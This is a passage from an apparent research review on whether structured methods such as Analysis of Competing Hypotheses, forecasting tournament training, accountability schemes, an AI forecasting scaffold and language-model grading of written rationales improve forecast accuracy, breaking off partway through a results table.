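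That comparison points to the main weakness of ACH on this problem, which is that it has no step for including base rates such as the tribes' population shares. Only 3 of the 25 analysts who used ACH took them into account. The evidence alone slightly favours the Acanda, the rarest tribe, and ranks the Dengo last, so someone who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but left out the population shares would choose the wrong tribe. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that ACH will diverge from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are as unequal as they were here, so ACH might have done better on a problem with four equally common tribes.

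ACH did help analysts rate how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. But in the ACH group, analysts who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly (the correlation with error was −0.10), while in the other group they were noticeably more accurate (−0.42). If this pattern is real, a grader who rewarded good assessment of evidence would have partly predicted which untrained analysts were accurate, but would have done little better than chance with the trained ones. With only 25 people in each group, however, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, and Mandel and colleagues say the finding needs repeating.

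### Does ACH reduce bias or inconsistency?

Heuer's main aim was to reduce bias, but the direct evidence on bias is not much better than the evidence on accuracy. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an early experiment that used a problem with more evidence than the usual laboratory tasks, to make it more like real analysis. In the version published in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without analytic experience but not among those with it, partly because the experienced group had less bias to begin with. There were 24 participants across four conditions, too few to support much of a conclusion.

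Martha Whitesmith's 2019 study tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people see evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that it did neither. Similarly, in a legal experiment with 191 law students, those who had learned ACH were no more likely than the others to ask questions that might clear the suspect, though both groups already preferred such questions. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

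Karvetski and Mandel ran a larger experiment with evidence closer to what analysts see. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave each one six graffiti cases. For each case, participants used a background check and two informants' reports to decide whether the suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came with verbal labels, such as "likely" or "fairly reliable", instead of numbers. Participants had first said what probability each label meant to them, so the experimenters could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should conclude from their own assumptions.

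This experiment measured coherence, meaning whether a person's judgments fit together, and not accuracy. ACH did not improve coherence on any measure. In both groups, people gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and they moved much less from 50% than their own assumptions implied. The six cases formed three pairs in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. People's answers were off from this by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference of borderline statistical significance.

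The matrix also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. Reports of a type that participants had called no better than a coin toss should have left the ACH scores level, but they shifted the scores towards the explanation they mentioned, by about a third as much as reports that participants considered certain.

A structured method can add inconsistency, because each step in a procedure such as ACH is itself a judgment on which two analysts, or one analyst on two days, can differ. Analysts and their managers often overlook this and assume that such a method must at least be more consistent than intuition. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock call this "noise neglect" in a 2018 critique of the techniques, and Karvetski and Mandel take up that critique. Following the steps may also take attention away from the problem. If so, the best analysts may lose the most by using ACH while the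 weakest gain a little, though nobody has tested this.

A technique aimed at one bias may also push people into the opposite one. In another experiment, the 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets had little need for correction. About two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, a fifth relied only on supporting evidence, and nine people relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly everyone who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence did.

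### The case for the techniques

The samples are small. Two of the papers on ACH report on the same 50 analysts, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none, though Whitesmith is right that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and that this does not by itself mean they lacked statistical power. Independent replications would also be valuable, because Mandel, a scientist at Canada's defence research agency and a persistent critic of ACH, is an author of most of the recent experiments.

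Some earlier work was more favourable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for ACH. A 2017 review also judged ACH effective and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that verdict because most of the studies were tiny, lacked proper control groups or never measured accuracy.

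The tasks were also artificial, since real analysts seldom get exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on an unclear one. This reply is only partly convincing, because ACH is supposed to stop analysts from overlooking explanations and clinging to a favourite. In the tribe problem, all the explanations were listed and participants had no reason to prefer one. Almost everyone in both groups considered all four tribes, so ACH's first step could improve little. The studies of confirmation bias are better evidence on this point, and their results are mostly discouraging.

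Another objection is that most of the trained analysts did not apply ACH in full. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule to count only the evidence against a hypothesis, while 19 also counted the evidence for it. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training. An agency needs to know that, but it does not show how the full method would perform.

The published figures for the tribes allow a rough check. Suppose an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe if it is true of fewer than half its members, and as highly inconsistent if it is true of only 10%. The Acanda, Bango and Conda tie at −7, and the Dengo come last at −9. But two of the facts, that the man has a job and that he does not have high social status, are unusual in all four tribes. If the analyst removes them in step 4 as unhelpful, the Conda lead with −3 and the other three tie at −5. The Conda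 are the right answer, but both removed facts are two and a half times as common among the Acanda and Bango as among the Conda, so they are evidence against the Conda. Strict use of ACH can therefore succeed on this problem, but only because discarding relevant evidence happens to offset the missing base rates.

Defenders can also say that accuracy was never the only aim. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues, when analysts want an audit trail showing what they considered and how they reached their judgment. A manager can look at a matrix and see which piece of evidence two analysts disagree about. This is useful if the matrix records how the analyst decided. In the experiment, however, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while every untrained analyst whose working could be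 checked reached a conclusion that matched it. A grader who rewarded thorough matrices would therefore sometimes reward one that had little to do with the analyst's answer.

The layout of the matrix might be part of the problem. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the table listed hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of the ACH layout.

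A flexible procedure may also work better than a strict one. In another experiment, reasoning was better with a flexible technique called TRACE than with a technique that had a fixed order of steps or with no technique. This supports flexible training if the goal is well-reasoned reports, but the experiment measured success by grading the reasoning process, not by checking accuracy.

One of Dhami and colleagues' findings does suggest that a grader could check whether analysts apply their scoring rule consistently. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 analysts who consistently applied their rule chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who applied it inconsistently. Five people are far too few to rely on, but analysts can be consistent with or without a set technique.

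### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The largest gains in the 2018 experiment came from coherentization, a calculation the researchers did after the analysts had finished. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities each analyst gave should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to far more. Coherentization replaces such a set of numbers with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so coherentization takes 5 points off each to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

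This correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35%. It helped the ACH group more, since that group's totals were further above 100%, and it left almost no difference between the two groups. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Averaging the answers of just three analysts provided most of that additional improvement.

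These figures overstate the analysts' skill. Answering 25% for every tribe gives an error of about 13 points, which is better than the typical corrected answer. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme values towards the middle. Averaging the real answers did put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers could not do. But the study used only one problem with one correct set of probabilities, and the average of 50 analysts was about as accurate as the population shares given in the question.

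Averaging judgments may be less useful when people make them with ACH. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using the method. Their averaged judgments were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the difference grew as more people's judgments were averaged. Participants using ACH also tended to mishandle repeated evidence, counting two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent.

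### A structured method for AI forecasters

AI systems can follow long procedures that people find tedious, and developers can build in the steps that ACH lacks. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested AuditForecast, a scaffold (a set of instructions and output requirements around a language model). They observed that AI forecasters usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then produce a probability, with no visible calculation connecting the evidence to the probability.

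AuditForecast makes the model start with a base probability, from a quantitative model if one fits the question. The AI then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out, and merges or drops any that overlap. It gives each factor a multiplier, above 1 if it favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no". The scaffold combines everything by Bayes' rule in its odds form, where p₀ is the base probability and the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

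final odds = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71 overnight, and a standard model of daily price movements gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The AI multiplied these odds by three factors it chose: 0.85 for a weak market, 0.78 for the shares' recent failures to stay above $300, and 1.12 for good company results. This gave final odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%. Three "deep research" agents, which write long reports from many searches, gave probabilities of 43%, 45% and 75%. The shares did not close above $300, but a single example is only weak evidence that the AI's method is more accurate.

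The main test used 831 questions from April and May 2026. Most came from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people bet on events, and the rest from a benchmark called FutureX. Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with the same AI model searching and reasoning freely. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the Brier scores were:

| Source | Questions | Free search | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
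| Polymarket | 562 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |

The scaffold also improved the overall scores of two other AI models on all three sources. In a smaller test on 90 Polymarket questions, it beat free search at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with the largest margin at low effort.

GPT-5.4's overall improvement averages about 0.014 per question. That would be hard to explain by chance if all 831 questions were independent, but many were about share prices in the same few weeks, so the effective sample size is smaller. A real benefit is still likely because the results agree across three AI models and three sources.

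The cause of the benefit is less clear, because AuditForecast changes several things at once. It directs the search, supplies a statistical model and replaces a prose judgment with a calculation. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4's score improved by 0.034 on cryptocurrency questions but by only 0.002 on sports, where it stayed close to 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.094. These results suggest that much of the gain comes from having a good statistical model for the question.

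Cao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the scaffold's parts by removing them one at a time on 37 questions. Letting the AI combine the factors in prose worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.082, and dropping the check for overlapping factors had about the same effect. Even if the full scaffold's probabilities were exactly right, the standard error of such a gap would be about 0.006 by MacKay's formula, slightly more than the gap. The test therefore cannot show that any single part helps.

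The explicit steps do make errors easier to find. On share-price questions that all resolved on 22 April, the AI listed news about a ceasefire with Iran as a factor in only about half of its forecasts, although the news drove the market that day and often appeared in its search summaries. An AI judge rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction, but it had access to the actual price movements. Its ratings may therefore partly reflect good luck, as the ratings of the bypass operation did.

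The experiment shows that forecasts made with AuditForecast are better on average than forecasts made without it. It does not show that the better-looking AuditForecast reports contain the better forecasts, and none of this evidence tests a process grader. All the questions resolved within a week, and over that short a period current prices and recent volatility are highly informative. No standard model exists for the question about halving colds by 2040, so the AI would follow the scaffold's instruction to fall back on its best qualitative assessment. The base probability and every multiplier would then be judgment calls, and multiplying them correctly would not make them more accurate.

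## What did forecasting tournaments show about method and accuracy?

Forecasting tournaments have tested methods on real events with thousands of people, whereas the experiments on ACH used invented problems and small groups. The best-known tournament is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock and Mellers.

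*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. For about nine months each year, volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 or whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. All the forecasters had a bachelor's degree or were about to finish one, and 83% were men. The project paid them $150 or $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

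The tournament used the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared error on "it happens" to the squared error on "it doesn't". On yes-or-no questions this is double the usual modern score, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Each forecast counted every day until it was replaced, so an outdated forecast continued to worsen the forecaster's score.

The project randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and to working alone or in teams. Team members were more accurate than people working alone. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, the original "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Their scores didn't slip towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. In the middle two weeks of a question, superforecasters scored 0.19 (lower is better), untrained members of ordinary teams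 0.32 and untrained individuals 0.39.

### An hour of training

Two online courses were on offer in the first year, and neither took more than an hour. One taught probability: look up base rates, average several estimates, beware of overconfidence. The other taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already trained their analysts to do. The project merged the two courses in the second year. In the third, it expanded the result into a ten-part checklist called CHAMPS KNOW:

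| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: find out how often similar events have happened |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust forecasts as news arrives and time passes |
| M | Use mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Hold post-mortems on past forecasts |
| S | Select the right questions to answer (later, the right effort for each) |
| K | Know the power players and what they want |
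| N | Learn the norms and protocols of the institutions involved |
| O | Consider other perspectives, such as those of popular movements |
| W | Allow for wildcards, such as accidents and shocks |

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 (both courses) | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
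| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

On the 0-to-1 version of the score, the gains are 0.01 to 0.025 per question, similar to AuditForecast's gain of 0.014 with GPT-5.4. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an hour of training was enough to put the average trained forecaster ahead of roughly 61% to 73% of untrained forecasters, depending on the year.

Forecasters were randomly assigned to receive training or not, so the difference is good evidence that the training caused the improvement. Extra effort doesn't explain the result, since in the fourth year trained forecasters spent 3.7 hours a week on the task and untrained ones spent 4.1. However, the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so if training affected who kept going, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

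The scenario course was the closest thing in the tournament to traditional tradecraft training, so its success contrasts with the poor results for ACH. But the two analyses of the first year differ on how well it worked. Chang and colleagues found no difference between the scenario and probability courses, while Mellers and colleagues, using a larger sample, found that the probability course worked better.

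The experiment tested the training as a package, so it doesn't show which parts helped, and the only evidence on that is correlational. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in each written explanation. Forecasts with "comparison classes" ticked had an average standardised score of 0.17, where lower is better, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. Forecasts with any box ticked averaged 0.42, slightly worse than those with none. Forecasts with post-mortems ticked had the worst average, 1.04. The likely reason, as Chang and colleagues point out, is that people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong. A grader who marked forecasters down for post-mortems would therefore be penalising them for learning from their mistakes.

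### Rewarding the method or the result

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested whether rewarding forecasters for good method could substitute for rewarding them for accuracy. In the fourth year of ACE, 1,850 forecasters were randomly assigned to three groups for ten months, with 137 questions to choose from. The process group was accountable for the quality of its reasoning, the outcome group for its accuracy, and the hybrid group for both equally. All the forecasters first took a 90-minute version of the CHAMPS KNOW training.

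The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy over the previous three years, mainly the number of forecasts per question, the number of links in each explanation, clicks on news stories, and the number of explanations the forecaster had marked as especially useful. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for insight in applying the checklist. They did not see the writer's name or probability. About 11 people rated each explanation, whereas three evaluate an ODNI report.

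To measure accuracy, the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. They also recorded how often the raters changed their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
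| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Neither (separate contest) | 0.411 | – |

The outcome group's score was 16% better than the process group's, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The hybrid group's score was 10% better than the process group's, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Both differences were statistically significant. Individuals in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group throughout.

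The comparison with people who answered for neither method nor outcome is much weaker. They took part in a separate contest with looser entry requirements, where the outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.282, an advantage of 0.49 standard deviations. But the people who answered for neither had no training or feedback, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they were randomly assigned to that group. Answering for method appears to be better than answering for nothing, but the experiment had no properly matched group to confirm it.

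The gap between process and outcome accountability was 0.018 points for individuals and 0.053 for group averages. The individual gap was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers replaced the Brier score with the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Process accountability may have made people reason alike, which would have hurt the averages more than the individuals, because a group's average forecast beats its typical member by more when the members disagree more. The researchers had expected some conformity, but they don't report how much the forecasts varied, and the two analyses weight days and questions differently.

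Averaging also seems to have removed the benefit of training. Untrained forecasters who were held accountable for results had a group score of 0.269, no worse than the 0.277 of the trained ones. Some of the errors that training corrects may cancel out in a large group anyway.

Explanations from the process group led readers to change their forecasts about 106 times in 1,000 readings, compared with 82 for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of the changes made the reader more accurate, and the average gain per change was about the same whichever group the writer came from. Readers therefore learned more in total from the process group only because they changed their forecasts more often. Some might have moved in the right direction anyway as the question's deadline approached, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. Process accountability seems to have made people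 more persuasive without making their own forecasts more accurate.

Chang and colleagues also found that in all three groups, forecasters who said they used the checklist more were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use the checklist, was the least accurate, so rewarding checklist use worked less well than rewarding accuracy.

This is the closest direct test of rewarding method against rewarding results, but it doesn't settle whether process grades predict accuracy. The researchers don't report how well the full process scores tracked accuracy within each group. The scores might have identified the better forecasters well and still been a poor target. The outcome group also had an advantage, because it received accuracy scores about three times a month while the process group received one grade a month. The researchers acknowledge that other guidelines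 or more detailed feedback might have worked better. For a question about 2040, nobody can give forecasters regular feedback on results, so the approach that did better here isn't available.

*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

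### Frequent, small updates

A forecaster's record shows some habits before any question resolves. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how 515 forecasters in the project revised their probabilities. It split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured the habits on one half and compared them with accuracy on the other.

Making small changes to a forecast correlated with accuracy at 0.45, and forecasting frequently correlated at 0.32. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11 points. People who made small, frequent changes had a Brier score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. About 85% of that gap came from better refinement and the rest from better calibration.

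Forecasters who updated often were no more accurate than others at the start of a question, but they became more accurate as it went on, partly because daily scoring rewards anyone who keeps up with the news. How often a forecaster updates is therefore little help in judging a first forecast. Forecasters who made small updates tended to start with accurate forecasts, so they had less to correct.

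Telling people to make smaller changes to their forecasts would be bad advice. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts as if everyone had made smaller changes, the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved them slightly, by 0.3%. Most people were changing their forecasts too little. A grader could use small changes to identify good forecasters, but only while the forecasters had no reason to fake them.

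A forecaster's track record also shows much of what these habits reveal. Once the researchers took past accuracy into account, the weight on the size of updates fell by three-quarters and the weight on their frequency by about half. Both habits still had some incremental validity, meaning that they improved on predictions made from past accuracy alone. They are most useful for judging a new forecaster with no record, who only has to be watched for a few months.

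### Comparison classes in written explanations

Ticking a box marked "comparison classes" is weak evidence that a forecaster used one. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for comparison classes in the text of forecasters' rationales. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017, which is a first step towards a base rate.

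The researchers trained a statistical model on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The model then gave every other explanation a score for how likely it was to contain one, relying on words such as "year", "last" and "average". They averaged the scores for each forecaster and compared them with accuracy:

| Forecasters | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| 485 paid online workers in a 2019 IARPA tournament | 0.18 |
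| Good Judgment Project, 1,948 yearly records | 0.32 |

Both correlations were significantly higher than the one between accuracy and explanation length, which was 0.12 for the online workers. Weighing opposing arguments correlated with accuracy about as strongly as using comparison classes, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. In the fourth year of ACE, the boxes people ticked to report their methods had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the scores based on their written explanations.

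The correlation of 0.32 probably overstates the link between the text scores and accuracy, because it pools superforecasters, teams and trained people with everyone else. Those groups were more accurate for several reasons and also used more comparison classes. The correlation of 0.18 avoids that problem but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Both correlations are across forecasters, so they aren't evidence about single forecasts. The model also detects vocabulary, so a writer who mentions last year's average and then ignores it could still score well.

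The fourth-year data suggest that this may happen when people are graded on method. Such grading added about 21 words to an explanation and, after allowing for length, raised the comparison-class score by as much as training did. Yet among trained people working alone, those graded only on method were no more accurate than those with no grade for method, with average standardised scores of 0.00 and 0.01. Karvetski and colleagues studied only people who wrote at least ten explanations, so the sample is selected, but the result fits the pattern in the main experiment.

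### Tests taken before forecasting

A buyer of forecasts could also test the forecaster first. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the accurate forecasters in ACE tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and a more open-minded way of thinking. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that intelligence, one of the traits measured beforehand, consistently predicted accuracy.

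*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. That is far higher than any figure for explanations or updating habits. But part of the test consists of real forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes the format, in which people give five increasing values that set out the range they expect for a future quantity. Nobody can score those answers until the quantity is known, which takes a month or more. In an earlier version, the cognitive tasks alone, such as extending patterns and revising probabilities, explained about 40% of the variance, and the full test explained just over 60%.

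The test can identify people who are likely to be accurate on average, but it can't distinguish a person's best forecasts from their worst. It was also designed for people. An AI system might solve every puzzle in it and still forecast badly, so the published figures may not hold for AI.

### Did the crowd beat the analysts?

The tournaments encouraged the view that crowds of forecasters do better than traditional intelligence analysis. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner seemed to confirm this. It compared intelligence reports with forecasts of the same events from a prediction market open only to US intelligence analysts, and the market was more accurate. But the reports didn't contain numerical forecasts for the questions, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

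Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell …*, reanalysed the data and argued that the estimates were unreliable. The five readers had given their own forecasts just before reading each report, and these had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they then attributed to it. The average Brier scores were:

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
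| Readers' first estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market before they opened the reports. They may have been more accurate afterwards, but that difference could be due to chance. The reports may have looked inaccurate because turning pages of prose into a single number is hard. Mandel concludes only that the study can't show whether the analysts were as good as the market. As a fairer test, Mandel suggests giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using the directive's seven verbal terms and others using numbers.

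## Do written explanations predict which forecasts will be right?

Most early work on forecasters' explanations, including Karvetski and colleagues' comparison-class score, relied on wording. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) tested whether software could recognise accurate forecasters from their explanations alone, using data on 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The best model was right 77% of the time at separating the top 200 forecasters from the bottom 200, compared with 50% for guessing. With the top and bottom 1,000, it was right 65% of the time. The accurate forecasters wrote more, expressed more uncertainty and referred more often to the past.

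A large language model can grade both the meaning of an explanation and its wording. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, which Karvetski, Huang and colleagues released in June 2026, uses one as a process grader and checks the grades against outcomes. People wrote all the explanations in the study, so the results may not hold for explanations written by AI.

### From sixty patterns to one grade

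The researchers listed 60 reasoning patterns from the research on forecasting and judgment, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and briefly defined each one. "Inside View", for example, describes a forecaster who analyses only the current situation and ignores how similar ones turned out. Before scoring the full sample, the researchers recorded whether they expected each pattern to be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

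The explanations came from the Good Judgment Project's four years in the ACE tournament. The full collection has 424,764, but many are stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only the first explanation each person gave on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463, half of them no longer than 35 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each explanation with the question, the date and the forecaster's probability, and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed) or 2 (clear). The whole job cost about $400.

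One of the questions was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster put the chance at 2%. The explanation began, "Time is rapidly running to actually have the talks." It added that the US kept making nuclear weapons part of the discussion and that Kim Jong Un had not yet shown any willingness to discuss them. The researchers don't publish GPT-4o's scores for this example, but their definitions suggest scores like these:

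| Pattern | Expected link with accuracy | Plausible score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Positive | 2 | Uses the approaching deadline as an argument |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Positive | 2 | 2% fits the argument that talks are very unlikely |
| Causal Reasoning | Neutral | 2 | Names the dispute that is blocking the talks |
| Statistical Reasoning | Positive | 0 | Gives no figures on how often stalled talks resume |
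| Inside View | Negative | 2 | Considers only the current dispute |
| Confirmation Bias | Negative | 1 | Gives only evidence against the talks |

To turn the scores into a single grade, the researchers used a statistical method called LASSO. They dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations. (Two of these were breaking a problem into smaller parts and assessing the credibility of a source, which many guides to good analysis recommend.) The grade, which the researchers call a composite score, is a weighted sum of the other 50 scores:

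grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀

Here x₁ to x₅₀ are the pattern scores, adjusted to a common scale, and b₁ to b₅₀ are their weights. LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (accuracy − grade)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₅₀|)

The first term is the error in predicting accuracy. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, so a pattern that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. The penalty reduces the risk of fitting the weights to chance features of the data. The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, by trying different values and testing the predictions on forecasts they had set aside.

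They also divided the 368 questions into five groups. They fitted the weights on four groups and used them to grade forecasts in the fifth, repeating this until every forecast had a grade. This way, no forecast's grade depended on the outcome of its own question. To adjust for question difficulty, the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. A positive difference means the forecaster did better than the median.

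### How closely grades tracked accuracy

The table compares the markers with 122 older text measures, including the comparison-class score, which the researchers combined in the same way.

| | Correlation of markers with accuracy | Correlation of older text measures with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast level (55,463 forecasts) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecaster level (1,770 yearly records) | 0.51 | 0.39 |

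The markers account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between individual forecasts and 26% of the variation between forecasters. If grades and accuracy followed bell curves, the better-graded of two randomly chosen forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. For two randomly chosen forecasters, the figure would be 67%.

Averaging explains much of the gap between the two levels. Suppose that lasting differences in skill cause 5% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts, and that luck and other things that change from question to question cause the other 95%. Suppose also that each forecaster always gets the same grade, and that these grades correlate with skill at 0.7. On single forecasts, the grades will correlate with accuracy at 0.7 × √0.05, or about 0.16. Averaging over 20 questions leaves the variation from skill unchanged and divides the rest by 20, so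 skill now accounts for 5/9.75, or about 51%, of the variation. The correlation rises to 0.7 × √0.51, or about 0.50, although the grader is no better.

Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, because the researchers also fitted separate weights and measured accuracy differently at each level. The forecaster-level measure covers the whole time a question is open, so it rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date. Some of the 0.51 may also come from comparing people who worked in teams with people who worked alone. One of the patterns with a large positive weight is agreeing with a teammate, which is possible only in a team, and the project's teams were more accurate anyway.

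These patterns had the largest weights:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast level | Forecast and Rationale Align (0.023), Inevitable or Impossible (0.011) | Extreme Confidence (−0.019), Confirmation Bias (−0.010) |
| Forecaster level | Forecast and Rationale Align (0.046), Timing (0.032), Teaming Agree (0.025) | Simplification Bias (−0.036), Forecast and Rationale Misalign (−0.031), Inside View (−0.027) |

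A forecast-level weight of 0.023 means that scoring one standard deviation higher on that pattern adds 0.023 to the predicted advantage over the crowd, if the other scores stay the same. Of the patterns with a clearly significant correlation with accuracy, 21 of 23 at the forecast level and 34 of 36 at the forecaster level went in the direction the researchers expected. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which accurate forecasters did slightly more often.

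The weights are harder to interpret one at a time. "Extreme Confidence" covers forecasters who say that an event will or won't happen, and "Inevitable or Impossible" covers those who call it certain or ruled out. The definitions are nearly the same, but one weight is negative and the other positive. GPT-4o may be separating unjustified certainty from justified certainty, such as when a deadline has almost passed. But when two patterns overlap this much, their weights can also reflect quirks of the data. "Statistical Reasoning" has a weight of only 0.001 at both levels, perhaps because overlapping patterns such as "Inside View" account for its link with accuracy.

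The most heavily weighted pattern concerns whether an explanation fits the forecaster's probability, so GPT-4o had to see that probability to grade it. If the crowd says 10% and a forecaster says 60%, the forecast is unlikely to beat the crowd, whatever the explanation. GPT-4o didn't see the crowd's figure, but it may have recognised an odd probability and marked the explanation down. The researchers tested six variations of the prompt, but none hid the probability, and they didn't compare the grades with a simple measure of how far each forecast was from the crowd's. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.19 comes from the reasoning.

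### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than strong ones

The grades were much better at identifying bad forecasts than at telling good ones from the best. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts by grade into nine equal groups. On average, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. From there upwards, better grades made little difference. The table shows how much average accuracy improved within each third of the grades, from its lowest group to its highest:

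| Third of the grades | Improvement for forecasts (Brier points) | Improvement for forecasters (standardised score) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.09 | 0.24 |
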